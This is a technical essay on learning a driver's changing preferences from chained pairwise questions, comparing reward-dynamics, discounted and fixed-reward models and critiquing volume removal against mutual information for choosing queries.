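Discounting does not help much if cut-ins and smooth stretches arrive in random order. Recent answers then predict the driver's next answer no better than old ones do, so giving the old ones less weight only makes the estimate less precise. At γ = 0.95, the predicted probability of overtaking varies around 0.59 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The log loss rises from 0.678 to about 0.69, which is close to what the robot would get by always predicting 50%.

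It does better when similar events come in long runs. Suppose the driver has spent hours on an empty motorway, so the estimate has settled at 0.47, and she then enters a city where somebody cuts in before every question. After n answers, the estimate will on average be:

0.70 − 0.23 × 0.95ⁿ

The estimate takes about 14 answers to get halfway to the correct figure. A smaller γ would shorten the delay but make the estimate fluctuate more. The choice of γ makes no difference for the first question after the first cut-in, because the robot has no answers from the rushed driver yet.

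*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* criticises Basu and colleagues' model for using several separate reward functions, or modes, and representing change as a transition among them. This is a fair complaint about some kinds of change. A person who is nervous around a new robot and slowly relaxes passes through many intermediate weightings, and may end up with one that matches none of the modes. The designer of a two-mode model has to assume that two weightings are enough, while a discounted estimate can move to any weighting.

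The discounted estimate can move to the person's new preferences only after she has given answers that reflect them. The cut-in is not an input to the discounted model, so the robot cannot use it to predict that she is about to change her mind. A model with transitions can make that prediction after a single event, provided that it has already learned how she reacts to such events. Each time she calms down, the discounted estimate also has to relearn her calm preferences, whereas the two-mode model keeps both sets of weights. A designer could combine the two ideas by discounting old answers when estimating w and β. The modes would then account for rapid changes, and the discount would let the model follow changes in her moods and her sensitivity to events over the years.

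Newer systems outside robotics mostly still track preferences as they change. *PREFER* (2026) uses a reader's feedback to tailor summaries of reviews. In one test, a simulated reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect of the reviews to another, and both versions of the system responded late because feedback arrives only after each interaction. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better because it was less likely to get stuck showing the old aspect. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an agent an explicit record of the user's preferences, which can change at any time in the paper's formal model. The agent revises this record from feedback when, for instance, the user's favourite drink changes.

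*PEARL* (2026) addresses the case where only some users' preferences change, so forgetting everything would waste good data about the others. In one simulation, 75% of users moved towards the reverse of their original preferences over three rounds of training, then kept their new preferences for seven more. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method that explored less. *PEARL* leaves out preferences that drift forever, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a period of change. That may be true of tastes in products, but the driver's preferences never settle, because every journey can make her rushed and calm again.

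### A fixed reward with a longer input

A more serious objection to modes is that we can explain the driver's preferences without saying that her reward changes. She could have one fixed reward function that takes into account what has just happened, so that she values overtaking after a cut-in differently from overtaking after a smooth stretch. Bıyık's remark that the environment's state can include other agents partly supports this view, but it concerns what the other cars do during a trajectory, not before it.

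A robot can't learn how preferences depend on its past behaviour if its reward is just a weighted sum of the features of the current and previous trajectories. Both options in a question follow the same previous trajectory, so its features add the same amount to both scores. The softmax choice model depends only on the difference between the scores, so that amount cancels out.

For the past to affect the choice, it has to change how much the current features count. One way to do this is to let the weights depend on the previous trajectory:

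R(ξ_prev, ξ) = (w + M·φ(ξ_prev))·φ(ξ)

M is a square matrix that turns the features of the previous trajectory into adjustments to the weights. For instance, one entry determines how much closeness in the previous trajectory raises the value of speed in the current one. The function itself never changes, so this is a fixed reward, and the standard method can learn it by treating each product of a past feature and a current feature as a new feature. This reward can match both 0.70 and 0.47 exactly.

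The table compares the models on the cut-in example, assuming each has enough data to reach its best fit. The discounted reward uses γ = 0.95 with events in random order, and reward dynamics uses a uniform G.

| Model | Chance of overtaking after a cut-in | After a smooth stretch | Log loss per answer (nats) | Numbers to learn with five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.678 | 5 |
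| Mixture of two rewards | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.678 | 11 |
| Discounted reward | 0.59 on average | 0.59 on average | about 0.69 | 5 |
| Fixed reward with longer input | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.649 | 30 |
| Reward dynamics, two modes | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.649 | 15 |

The longer input adds many numbers to learn because M has an entry for every pair of features. With two features, both successful models need six numbers, but with the five that Basu and colleagues used, the longer input needs 30 and the two-mode model needs 15. The extra numbers are hard to learn when each answer gives so little information. Adding modes removes this advantage, since with five features a three-mode model needs 25 numbers and a four-mode model needs 35.

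Under the uniform G that Basu and colleagues implemented, the two models are hard to tell apart from single answers. They are not mathematically identical, because an average of two softmax models is not itself a softmax model, but the difference is very small. Suppose the driver has a third option of hanging well back, with features (0.2, 0). After a smooth stretch, the two-mode model predicts that she prefers overtaking to hanging back 41.3% of the time. A reward with the longer input that matches her other two comparisons, overtaking against yielding and yielding against hanging back, would predict 41.0%, which is too close to distinguish with any realistic number of questions.

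The models' predictions differ more for extreme events. A driver with two modes cannot be more than fully rushed, so however badly the last trajectory went, she chooses to overtake at most 74% of the time. A fixed reward with the longer input has no such ceiling. If its log-odds of overtaking rise linearly with the gap between the rushed and calm scores of the last trajectory, and match the two known cases, it predicts that she will overtake 88% of the time after a trajectory with a gap of 6, which is much worse than the cut-in's 2.16. People's irritation probably does level off somewhere, which favours the two-mode model, but not necessarily where that model puts the limit. The study by Basu and colleagues does not show which model is more accurate, because they did not fit a fixed reward, with or without the longer input, to their participants' answers.

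Son and colleagues gave a language model the date of each comparison as part of the prompt, so that one fixed model could in principle learn how preferences depended on time. It did barely better than ordinary training without dates. This is little evidence against the longer input, because the test date was later than every date in the training data and the model had to extrapolate. Cut-ins, by contrast, keep happening, so a robot that has seen how a driver answers after twenty of them has relevant data for the next one.

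Modes have a clearer advantage when moods last. Under a sticky G, a reward that depends on only one previous trajectory misses the lingering effect of earlier events. The designer could add more trajectories to the input, but with five features each one adds 25 weights. The mode carries the same kind of information forward without new weights, since the designer sets G in advance.

If the driver's mode lasts, the robot can also learn from the options she rejects. Suppose that G gives her a 0.8 chance of staying in her current mode, and that the robot starts with equal probabilities for calm and rushed. The car then yields, which scores the same in both modes. If the car yielded without asking her, the robot still gives her a 50% chance of being rushed in the next trajectory. If she chose yielding over overtaking, she was probably calm, and the chance falls to 38%. A fixed reward whose only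 extra input is the previous trajectory must make the same prediction in both cases, because that trajectory is the same. The two-mode model also does this if G is uniform.

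## Learning the rewards and the transitions from chained questions

A two-mode model is useful only if the robot knows the driver's reward weights, w, and the weights that govern her changes of mode, β. It cannot observe her mode, so it has to infer both sets of weights from the clips she picks. Bıyık warns that this is not necessarily easier than learning a plain mixture of rewards. The past helps the robot infer which mode produced each answer, but the robot also has to learn how the past affects her mode.

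### What separate comparisons leave out

If the robot does not record what happened before each question, it cannot separate the driver's answers after cut-ins from those after smooth stretches. Across all the answers combined, the driver chooses overtaking 59% of the time, and a fixed reward matches that figure exactly.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a more general result for a model in which each person has a hidden, stable type and gives anonymous answers that must favour one of two options. Such answers reveal the average preference on a question but not how much the types differ. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, or from two equal camps that always choose opposite options. Asking the same person twice distinguishes these cases. If the types differ, two answers from one person tend to agree, and the covariance between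 them equals the variance between types.

The driver's mode can serve as a type. In the running example, two answers to the same question from unrelated moments disagree 48% of the time. If the robot could ask twice while she stayed in one mode, they would disagree 42% of the time. This six-percentage-point difference is the only evidence of the modes in repeated answers to this question, and it appears only if a mode lasts from one answer to the next.

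Asking about many different pairs of trajectories may not solve the problem. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example of two different mixtures of softmax choice models that produce the same distribution of answers to every comparison of two or three items.

In both results, the learner cannot use what happened before an answer. A robot that knows which answers followed a cut-in can compare overtaking rates of 70% and 47%, a difference of 23 points rather than six. The learner therefore needs to control, or at least record, the experience before each question.

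### A demonstration and two comparisons

Basu and colleagues include that experience in the question. They use a hierarchical query, a chain of sub-queries in which each set of options continues the trajectory the person chose in the previous sub-query.

The chain starts with a demonstration, a single clip that the driver watches without being asked a question. Suppose it shows a car cutting in front of hers. In the first comparison, she chooses between two continuations of the demonstration, one in which her car overtakes and one in which it yields. Both options in the second comparison start where her chosen clip ended, so if she chose to overtake, the second comparison is about what to do after overtaking.

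Each clip she chooses therefore gives information about her reward weights in her current mode. It is also an experience that may change her mode before the next question, and her second answer gives information about that change.

The general method allows any number of comparisons, and Bıyık also allows more than two options in each, but the implementation uses two comparisons of two clips each. Recording everything in advance would require seven clips, of which the driver would see five, because the second comparison needs a different pair for each possible first answer. Each extra comparison roughly doubles the number of clips to prepare, so long chains are practical only if the software can generate continuations while the person waits.

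### If the demonstration does not reset the mode

A driver may carry a bad mood from one query into the next. Basu and colleagues use the demonstration to reset her mode. They assume that her next mode depends only on her current experience, so she should react to the new demonstration in the same way whatever happened in the previous query.

The method gives the starting mode the same probabilities at the beginning of every query, as if the driver had forgotten the previous query. If G is uniform, the transition formula already implies this reset, because the mode before the demonstration has no effect on the mode after it. With any other G, the reset is an additional assumption.

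Suppose the driver has a 0.8 chance of staying in her current mode, before accounting for the trajectory's effect, but the robot assumes a uniform G. The previous query left her rushed, and the new demonstration is a smooth stretch of road. The robot estimates a 0.23 chance that she is rushed at the first comparison, but the true chance is 0.55. If she overtakes because she is still rushed, the robot will partly attribute her choice to the smooth stretch or to her calm preferences.

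Over many queries, leftover moods make her seem less sensitive to events than she is. If she is equally likely to arrive calm or rushed, she will be rushed with probability 0.83 after a cut-in and 0.31 after a smooth stretch. With the same β, a uniform G would give 0.90 and 0.23. A robot that fits a uniform G to the first pair of probabilities will estimate α = β_calm − β_rushed at about 70% of its true value. Randomizing the query order at least prevents old moods from regularly coinciding with particular demonstrations. If frustrating chains always came before smooth demonstrations, the robot could infer that smooth roads annoy her.

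The demonstration can also fail to affect the driver. If she feels nothing when she watches a cut-in on a screen, her mode does not depend on the clip and the best estimate of α is zero. Basu and colleagues describe the demonstration in their user study only as "an attempt" to set the person's initial mode, and concede that their simulator may not be realistic enough to provoke anger or frustration.

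A designer could show several neutral clips before each demonstration to let old moods fade, though this would lengthen the session. Another option is to treat the whole session as one long chain and carry the probability of each mode from one query to the next. This would remove the need for a reset, but G would have to describe how long the person's moods last.

### Adding up the possible modes

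To learn from a chain, the robot computes the probability of the driver's answers under each candidate (w, β). Her mode at each step is unknown, so for every possible sequence of modes, the robot multiplies the probabilities of her mode changes by the probabilities of her choices, then adds up the results.

Let ξ₀ be the demonstration, ξᵢ the clip that she chooses in comparison i, and aᵢ that choice. The mode during the demonstration is m₀, and the mode during comparison i is mᵢ. For s comparisons, the probability of the answers is:

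P(a₁, …, aₛ | w, β) = Σ P(m₀) · Π P(mᵢ₋₁ → mᵢ | ξᵢ₋₁) · P(aᵢ | mᵢ, w)

The sum runs over all sequences m₀, m₁, …, mₛ, and the product runs over the comparisons from 1 to s. The first factor in the product is the transition formula, which contains β and G. The second is the softmax choice model with the weights of mode mᵢ. The probability also depends on the clips in the query, which the notation leaves out.

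With k modes and s comparisons there are kˢ⁺¹ possible mode sequences, which is 8 for two modes and two comparisons but 729 for three modes and five comparisons. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces visible results, so the standard forward algorithm can compute the sum without listing every sequence. It keeps one running probability for each mode. At each comparison, it uses the last trajectory to predict the next mode, then uses the answer to revise the prediction. The work grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so long chains are easy to compute, though tedious for the person answering.

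One step of this calculation for the cut-in looks as follows, with a uniform G and the driver's weights known:

| Mode | Probability after the cut-in | Chance of overtaking in this mode | Product | Probability after she chooses to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.664 | 0.94 |
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.040 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.704, the probability that she overtakes. Dividing each product by this total gives the last column. Her answer raises the probability of the rushed mode from 0.90 to 0.94. If she had yielded, it would have fallen to 0.79. The probability was already high, and even a rushed driver sometimes yields, so one answer does not change the robot's estimate much.

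### The version used in practice

Basu and colleagues implement the case with two modes, two comparisons and a uniform G. The probability of entering a mode is then the softmax of the mode-utilities, which we can write as s_m(ξ). It has no dependence on the previous mode, so the sum over m₀ comes to one and disappears. They write what remains as a sum over four paths:

P(a₁, a₂ | w, β) = Σ_{m₁, m₂} s_{m₁}(ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m₁, w) · s_{m₂}(ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m₂, w)

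This formula simplifies further. The first two factors depend only on m₁ and the last two only on m₂, so we can sum over each mode separately:

P(a₁, a₂ | w, β) = [Σ_m s_m(ξ₀) · P(a₁ | m, w)] · [Σ_m s_m(ξ₁) · P(a₂ | m, w)]

Each bracket is the probability of one answer. It averages the softmax choice models of the two modes, weighted by how likely the previous trajectory makes each mode.

As a check, suppose that the driver overtakes after the cut-in, gets a second choice between overtaking and yielding with the same features as before, and overtakes again. The four paths are:

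| Mode in first comparison | Mode in second comparison | Probability of this path and both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | Rushed | 0.174 |
| Rushed | Calm | 0.167 |
| Calm | Rushed | 0.011 |
| Calm | Calm | 0.010 |

They add up to 0.362. The first bracket is 0.704, as before. The first overtaking makes her rushed in the second comparison with probability 0.35, so the second bracket is 0.35 × 0.74 + 0.65 × 0.39, or about 0.514. The product of the two brackets is also 0.362.

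In this version of the model, the likelihood factorises, so the two chained answers have the same likelihood as answers to two separate questions, one asked after the driver watches the cut-in and one asked after she watches her car overtake. The robot could store each answer as a record of the previous trajectory, the two options and the choice, then shuffle the records without changing what it learns. Chaining the questions still saves time, because the clip she chooses also sets up the next question. It may also make the experience more convincing, since the second comparison follows from her own decision.

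In this model, the driver's mood no longer persists from one question to the next. The robot has just inferred that she was rushed with probability 0.94, but this has no effect on its next prediction. After the car overtakes, it gives her a 0.35 chance of being rushed, the same as if it had been certain that she was calm. Under a sticky G, her answer would help predict her next one. A uniform G removes this link between answers, which Saravanan and colleagues use to detect hidden types.

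Basu and colleagues let the designer choose only which changes of mode are possible. They say they do this to eliminate the normalising constant Z from the transition formula. With two modes, each row of G then either treats the modes equally or makes the next mode certain, so G cannot represent a mood that usually lasts but sometimes ends. The restriction also saves very little computation, because Z is only a sum over the modes and the forward algorithm handles any G. Letting G favour staying in the current mode would have been an easy extension, although the designer would still have had to choose how strongly to favour it.

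### Updating the belief about w and β

Once the driver has answered a whole chain, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as it would for a fixed reward:

p(w, β | a₁, …, aₛ) ∝ P(a₁, …, aₛ | w, β) · p(w, β)

The result becomes the prior for the next chain. Because of the reset assumption, the likelihood of all the chains so far is the product of their separate likelihoods.

Before the first chain, Basu and colleagues treat all permitted values of (w, β) as equally likely. The cap on the length of each weight vector keeps the space bounded, which a uniform distribution requires. They also require the first entries of the β vectors to be in order, because swapping the names of the modes would otherwise give different parameter values with the same predictions.

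A single answer gives little information about the transitions. Suppose the robot knows both of the driver's reward functions but is unsure whether events affect her mode. Under one hypothesis, α is (1.2, −1.2), as in the running example. Under the other, α is zero, so she is equally likely to be calm or rushed whatever happens. The robot initially assigns each hypothesis a probability of 0.50.

| What happens | Probability if events affect her | Probability if they do not | Belief that events affect her |
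|---|---|---|---|
| She overtakes after a cut-in | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| She then yields after a smooth stretch | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Both answers fit the first hypothesis better, but the belief in it has risen only to 0.60. The odds reach 19 to 1 after about 100 answers on average, half of them given after each event. A real robot would need more answers, because it has to learn the reward weights from them too.

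### Why the robot samples from its belief

A grid with only ten values for each of the 15 numbers in the five-feature model would have 10¹⁵ points, so the robot represents its belief with a set of sampled candidates.

For a fixed reward, the softmax probability of an answer is log-concave in w, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. A product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the belief keeps a single peak however many answers the robot multiplies together. Any candidate between two good ones is therefore at least as probable as the less probable of the two. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use a log-concave distribution over the weights and bound the number of questions their method needs to converge.

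A sum of log-concave functions is not necessarily log-concave, and the two-mode likelihood adds the probabilities from different modes. Bıyık illustrates the result with the related mixture model. In the example, two reward functions each have one weight and account for half of the answers. One answer is a choice of a trajectory with feature value 50 over one with −50, and another is the reverse choice. A positive weight explains the first answer and a negative weight explains the second, so the model fits well when the weights have opposite signs. The weights (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) both fit well, but their average, (0.4, 0.4), fits very badly because it makes the second answer almost impossible.

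The rule about the order of the modes removes mirror-image solutions like these in the reward-dynamics model, but the likelihood is still not log-concave, even for a single answer. If the driver overtakes, lowering the rushed mode's preference for overtaking reduces the probability of her answer only down to a floor set by the calm mode. The logarithm of that probability levels off instead of continuing to fall, so it curves upwards on the way.

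Basu and colleagues say they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm because the distribution is not log-concave. The algorithm can sample from a distribution of any shape if its density can be computed up to a constant factor. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had already used an adaptive Metropolis algorithm for a single reward, so the choice was less of a departure than the stated reason suggests. To speed up sampling, they replaced the softmax probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ is the features of the chosen clip minus those of the rejected one. This approximation is also log-concave. The same family of algorithms still applies with reward dynamics, but the sampler may now have to cross regions of low probability between peaks.

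The algorithm takes a random walk through the candidates. At each step, it adds a small random amount to each number in the current candidate to make a new one. The new candidate's score is the probability of all the answers so far under that candidate, multiplied by its prior probability. If the new candidate scores higher than the current one, the walk moves there. If it scores lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one. Otherwise the walk stays where it is and counts the current candidate again. A candidate that breaks a length limit has a prior probability of zero, so the walk always rejects it.

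If the only data were the driver's choice to overtake after the cut-in, a proposed move from α = 0 to α = (1.2, −1.2), with the reward weights unchanged, would have a ratio of 0.704/0.565, or about 1.25, so the walk would accept it. The walk would accept the reverse move with probability 0.80. Real steps would be much smaller. In the long run, this rule makes the walk spend time at each candidate in proportion to its probability. Because the rule uses only ratios, the robot never has to compute the constant that makes the belief add up to one.

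In practice, a walk can stay on one hill for so long that it misses another. For the mixture model, Bıyık therefore runs 100 walks in parallel and keeps only the last candidate from each. In the example with two contradictory answers, 100 walks of 20 steps covered both solutions far more evenly than one walk of 2,000 steps, although both approaches produced about 100 samples. The full experiments with the mixture model used walks of 200 steps and random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.15.

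Short parallel walks tend to end on hills near where they started, so the share of samples on a hill depends on the starting points as well as the hill's probability. This does little harm when the hills are mirror images with equal probability. With reward dynamics, though, one hill might represent a driver who reacts strongly to cut-ins and another a driver who is inconsistent. If the walks take too few steps, the robot could misjudge how likely each kind of driver is.

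## Choosing which questions to ask

A chain of two comparisons gives the robot at most two bits of information, one per answer. The two-mode model has 15 numbers. If each can take ten values, identifying one combination takes about 50 bits, so the robot would need at least 25 chains even if every answer gave a full bit. A fixed reward with five such numbers would take about 17 bits. Real answers give much less than one bit each, because people are inconsistent and the driver's mode is unknown.

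The robot can save some of the person's time by using its current belief to choose the next question. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to do it, so Bıyık plans only one question ahead. Basu and colleagues do the same with chains, choosing each one by volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues had already used for fixed rewards.

### Volume removal

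When the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each possible preference by the probability of the person's answer given that preference. Before the robot rescales these products, they add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. In the earlier example of a driver who picked the clip of a car overtaking, the two products were 0.44 and 0.19. They add up to 0.63, so her answer removed 0.37.

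For a chain of two comparisons, the robot looks for the demonstration and options that maximise the expected volume removed:

E_{a₁,a₂} E_{w,β} [1 − P(a₁, a₂ | w, β)]

There are four possible pairs of answers. Let p_a be the robot's predicted probability of pair a, averaged over its belief about w and β. That pair would remove a volume of 1 − p_a, so the expected volume is:

Σ_a p_a (1 − p_a) = 1 − Σ_a p_a²

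The robot estimates each p_a by averaging over its sampled candidates. Maximising the expected volume then amounts to minimising this sum over the four answer pairs:

Σ_a [Σ_{samples} P(a | w, β)]²

Basu and colleagues search a database of 10,000 randomly generated chains. The procedure is:

1. Draw samples of (w, β) from the current belief with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.
2. For every chain in the database, compute the probability of each answer pair under each sample, and add up the probabilities for each pair.
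3. Square the four totals, add the squares together and pick the chain with the smallest result.
4. Show the driver that chain and record her two answers.
5. Update the belief with both answers and go back to step 1.

With 1,000 samples, step 2 requires calculating 40 million probabilities, which is manageable because each calculation is short. The alternative is to construct new clips for each question by optimising the robot's movements. In one of Bıyık's studies with a robot arm, this took about 45 seconds per question, and several participants complained about the wait.

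Active selection relies more heavily than a random order does on the assumption that each demonstration resets the driver's mode, and this drawback matters more here than it does for a fixed reward. The robot chooses each demonstration based on her previous answers, which may reflect her mood, and it can no longer ask its chains in a random order to limit the harm from leftover moods.

### Why a useless question gets the top score

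Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question whose options are all identical, even though the robot can learn nothing from the answer.

The same proof works for a chain. The four probabilities p_a add up to one, which lets us rewrite the objective as:

1 − Σ_a p_a² = 3/4 − Σ_a (p_a − 1/4)²

The last sum is never negative, so no chain can score more than 3/4, and a chain scores 3/4 exactly when all four answer pairs are equally likely. Suppose both comparisons offer two identical clips. The driver chooses each option with probability 1/2 whether she is calm or rushed, because the two rewards are equal in either mode. Each answer pair then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 under every candidate (w, β), so the chain scores 3/4. But her answers don't change the belief, because every candidate gives them the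 same probability.

The rewritten objective depends only on how evenly the robot's predictions are spread over the four answer pairs. The predictions can be evenly spread because the robot has a lot to learn or because the driver would choose at random, and volume removal does not distinguish these two cases.

Questions with nearly identical options are hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half means asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could do reliably.

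With a fixed reward, the problem is particularly bad for the first question. If the robot starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors up to length 1, every w is as likely as its opposite, so each clip in any pair has an average probability of 1/2 of being chosen. Every question therefore ties with the useless one that compares two identical clips. In practice the robot uses a finite sample of weights, which by chance slightly favours one clip in most pairs and so lowers their score. Identical clips still score exactly 1/2, the maximum for a single comparison.

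Volume removal had still worked in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. The software that constructed the clips usually got stuck at a local optimum, and the question there was often more informative than the best-scoring one. An exhaustive search of a database doesn't get stuck, so it finds the best-scoring question. Probably none of the 10,000 random chains has exactly identical options, but any with nearly identical options will score close to 3/4.

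Sadigh and colleagues proved that, for a fixed reward, choosing questions one at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best possible sequence, given somewhat more questions. This guarantee does little to ensure that the robot learns, because a chain with identical options removes three-quarters of the remaining volume every time. Ten such chains would remove more than 99.999% of the original volume and teach the robot nothing. Bıyık makes the same point more generally by observing that the guarantee concerns the belief before rescaling.

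### Mutual information

Bıyık and his co-authors propose choosing the question with the highest mutual information between the answers and the parameters. This is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about w and β, measured in bits. One can write it as a difference between two entropies, where entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

I = H(a₁, a₂) − E_{w,β} [H(a₁, a₂ | w, β)]

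The first term measures how unpredictable the answers are to the robot now. The second measures how unpredictable they would remain if the robot knew the driver's parameters exactly. With M samples, the estimate is:

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_{samples} Σ_a P(a | w, β) · log₂ [P(a | w, β) / p_a]

This uses the same probabilities as volume removal, so the amount of computation is about the same.

If the options are identical, both entropies are 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so the best question under volume removal is among the worst under this measure. Now suppose the candidates fall into four equally likely groups, each certain to give a different pair of answers. The first entropy is still 2 bits but the second is zero, so the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum. Volume removal gives both chains the same score, 3/4.

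The running example shows how the two methods can give different results. As in the earlier case, the robot is unsure only whether events affect the driver's mode, and it gives equal probability to α = (1.2, −1.2) and α = 0. Each chain begins with the cut-in and offers the same pair of options in both comparisons.

| Options | Volume-removal score | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.750 | 0 |
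| Tailgating at speed (2.5, 2.5) or hanging well back (0.2, 0) | 0.739 | 0.046 |
| Overtaking (2.0, 1.5) or yielding (0.5, 0.5) | 0.730 | 0.016 |

A robot using volume removal would pick the identical clips. A robot using mutual information would pick the comparison between tailgating and hanging back. That comparison is nearly three times as informative as the one between overtaking and yielding, because calm and rushed drivers disagree about it more. The robot needs one bit of information to tell which hypothesis is true, so it makes little progress even with the best of these chains.

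Bıyık and colleagues describe questions with high mutual information as easy for the person, because she can answer them confidently, but this description fits a fixed reward better than it fits reward dynamics. The more consistent driver, who overtakes 10% of the time when calm and 99% when rushed, finds the question easy in either mode. But if the demonstration leaves her equally likely to be calm or rushed, even a robot that knew her parameters could predict only that she will overtake about 55% of the time. The second entropy includes this uncertainty about her mode, so maximising mutual information will tend to select demonstrations that push her strongly towards one mode.

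The robot can also use mutual information to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty in bits, based on how long it takes or how repetitive it is. Bıyık proves that the robot should stop when no remaining question's mutual information exceeds its penalty. The proof doesn't specify the penalties, so the designer has to set them by judging how patient the person is.

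Choosing one question at a time to maximise mutual information has no general guarantee of coming close to the best sequence of questions. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed such a guarantee on the grounds that mutual information is submodular, which roughly means that extra questions bring diminishing returns. In his later thesis, Bıyık says that submodularity is not enough when each question depends on earlier answers, and that the one-step method can do much worse than the best sequence in some contrived cases. The support for mutual information is therefore mainly experimental.

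### How the methods perform

Bıyık first compared mutual information with volume removal for a single fixed reward. Simulated users answered questions about four tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, and the software chose each question from 500,000 random pairs. It learned faster with mutual information in all four tasks. Letting users answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because identical clips no longer get the top score when there is a third answer, but learning was still faster with mutual information.

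Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour learned with mutual information.

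The evidence closest to the two-mode problem comes from Bıyık's work on mixtures of rewards. He simulated 75 pairs of experts. Each pair answered 15 questions, ranking six trajectories each time. The tasks were LunarLander and FetchBanana, the lunar landing and banana shelving tasks from his user studies. He measured how well each learned model predicted the answers to new random questions.

In LunarLander, volume removal did worse than choosing questions at random. Mutual information needed about 35% fewer rankings than random questions, and about 60% fewer than volume removal, to reach the same final accuracy. It would therefore need about six rankings to match what volume removal achieved with 15. In FetchBanana, mutual information needed about 25% fewer rankings than either alternative.

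The results for recovering the true parameters were less consistent. Mutual information was clearly better in LunarLander, but the differences in FetchBanana were not statistically significant. Bıyık suggests that FetchBanana was easier, with only 351 trajectories to choose from, most of which had extreme values on some features. If almost any question was useful there, choosing carefully would have helped less.

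Two studies with people gave similar results. The 24 people who ranked LunarLander flights answered 15 questions chosen by mutual information and 15 chosen at random. The mutual information questions reached the final accuracy of the random ones after nine or ten rankings, which is about 35% fewer questions. For the 13 pairs of people who ranked the banana trajectories, the reduction was about 10%. Bıyık left volume removal out of both studies because it had already performed worse than random questions in simulation.

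These results suggest that volume removal is a poor choice for learning several reward functions, but they do not show whether it is also a poor choice for chained questions. A ranking of six trajectories has 720 possible answers, compared with four for a chain of two comparisons, and a mixture has no β to learn. Basu and colleagues tested volume removal against random chains on simulated drivers, and it sped up learning for one of the two modes. Bıyık writes that choosing chained questions by mutual information could avoid the flaws of volume removal, but his thesis reports no test of this. Switching would be easy because both methods need the same samples and likelihood.

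Mutual information may not be the best target either. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that mutual information treats uncertainty about every reward parameter as equally important, even if some parameters hardly affect what the robot will do. Their method lets the designer specify a measure of how similar two reward functions are in practice, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions most similar by that measure. In their experiments, which assume a fixed reward, this method did up to 85% better than mutual information at learning rewards that also worked in a new setting.

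The designer could compare two candidates (w, β) for the driver by checking whether they predict the same choices after the same events. Under one candidate, cut-ins might nearly always make her rushed, while under another they do so less often but she is more determined to overtake when rushed. If both predict that she will overtake after 70% of cut-ins, and their predictions also match in the other situations the car is likely to meet, the car has no practical reason to ask which is right.

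## What the answers can and cannot reveal

Some candidate models of the driver's reward dynamics match one another in the probability they give each possible answer, so the robot cannot tell these models apart, however well it chooses its questions. A model is identifiable if unlimited answers would determine a single set of parameters. Whether the two-mode model is identifiable depends on which parameters one asks about and on what the driver saw before each question.

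### Only differences between mode-utilities matter

The driver's next mode depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same vector to β_calm and β_rushed has no effect. Weights of (0.7, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.7) would make her rushed just as often as the running example's (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). The answers can therefore reveal only the difference between the two vectors, α, which is what Basu and colleagues estimate. With k modes, they would estimate k − 1 differences, each relative to the last mode.

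The robot can learn that closeness shifts the driver from calm towards rushed, but not whether closeness makes the rushed mode more attractive or the calm mode less attractive, because she would behave the same way in either case. The reward weights don't have this ambiguity, because adding the same vector to w_calm and w_rushed would change her choices in both modes.

Each preceding trajectory gives information about only one number, α·φ(ξ). With five features, the robot needs at least five trajectories with linearly independent feature vectors to determine α. If every cut-in in its database is equally slow and equally close, the robot can't tell whether the slowness or the closeness upsets the person.

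### Which mode is which

Under a uniform G, swapping the names of the modes does not affect the predictions. But this swapping, which statisticians call label switching, makes each mode's average weights meaningless, since half of the robot's samples may list the calm weights first and the other half the rushed weights.

Basu and colleagues prevent this by ordering the modes according to the first entry of β, a rule they take from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016). With two modes, the rule requires the first entry of α to be positive. In the running example, that entry is the weight on speed, 1.2, so calm is always mode 1.

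The rule becomes unstable when the first feature has little effect on the driver's mood. Suppose the designer had listed the car's heading first, and the first entry of α was estimated from the answers as 0.1, give or take 0.3. In about 37% of the samples, that entry would be negative under the original labels, so the rule would swap the labels. Averaging the samples would then give reward weights of (0.52, −0.68) for mode 1 and (0.68, −0.52) for mode 2, although the true weights are (0.3, −0.9) and (0.9, −0.3). The two modes would appear similar even though they are quite different in each sample. A designer can avoid this by ordering the modes by a feature that clearly affects the driver's mood, or by relabelling the samples afterwards so that they match.

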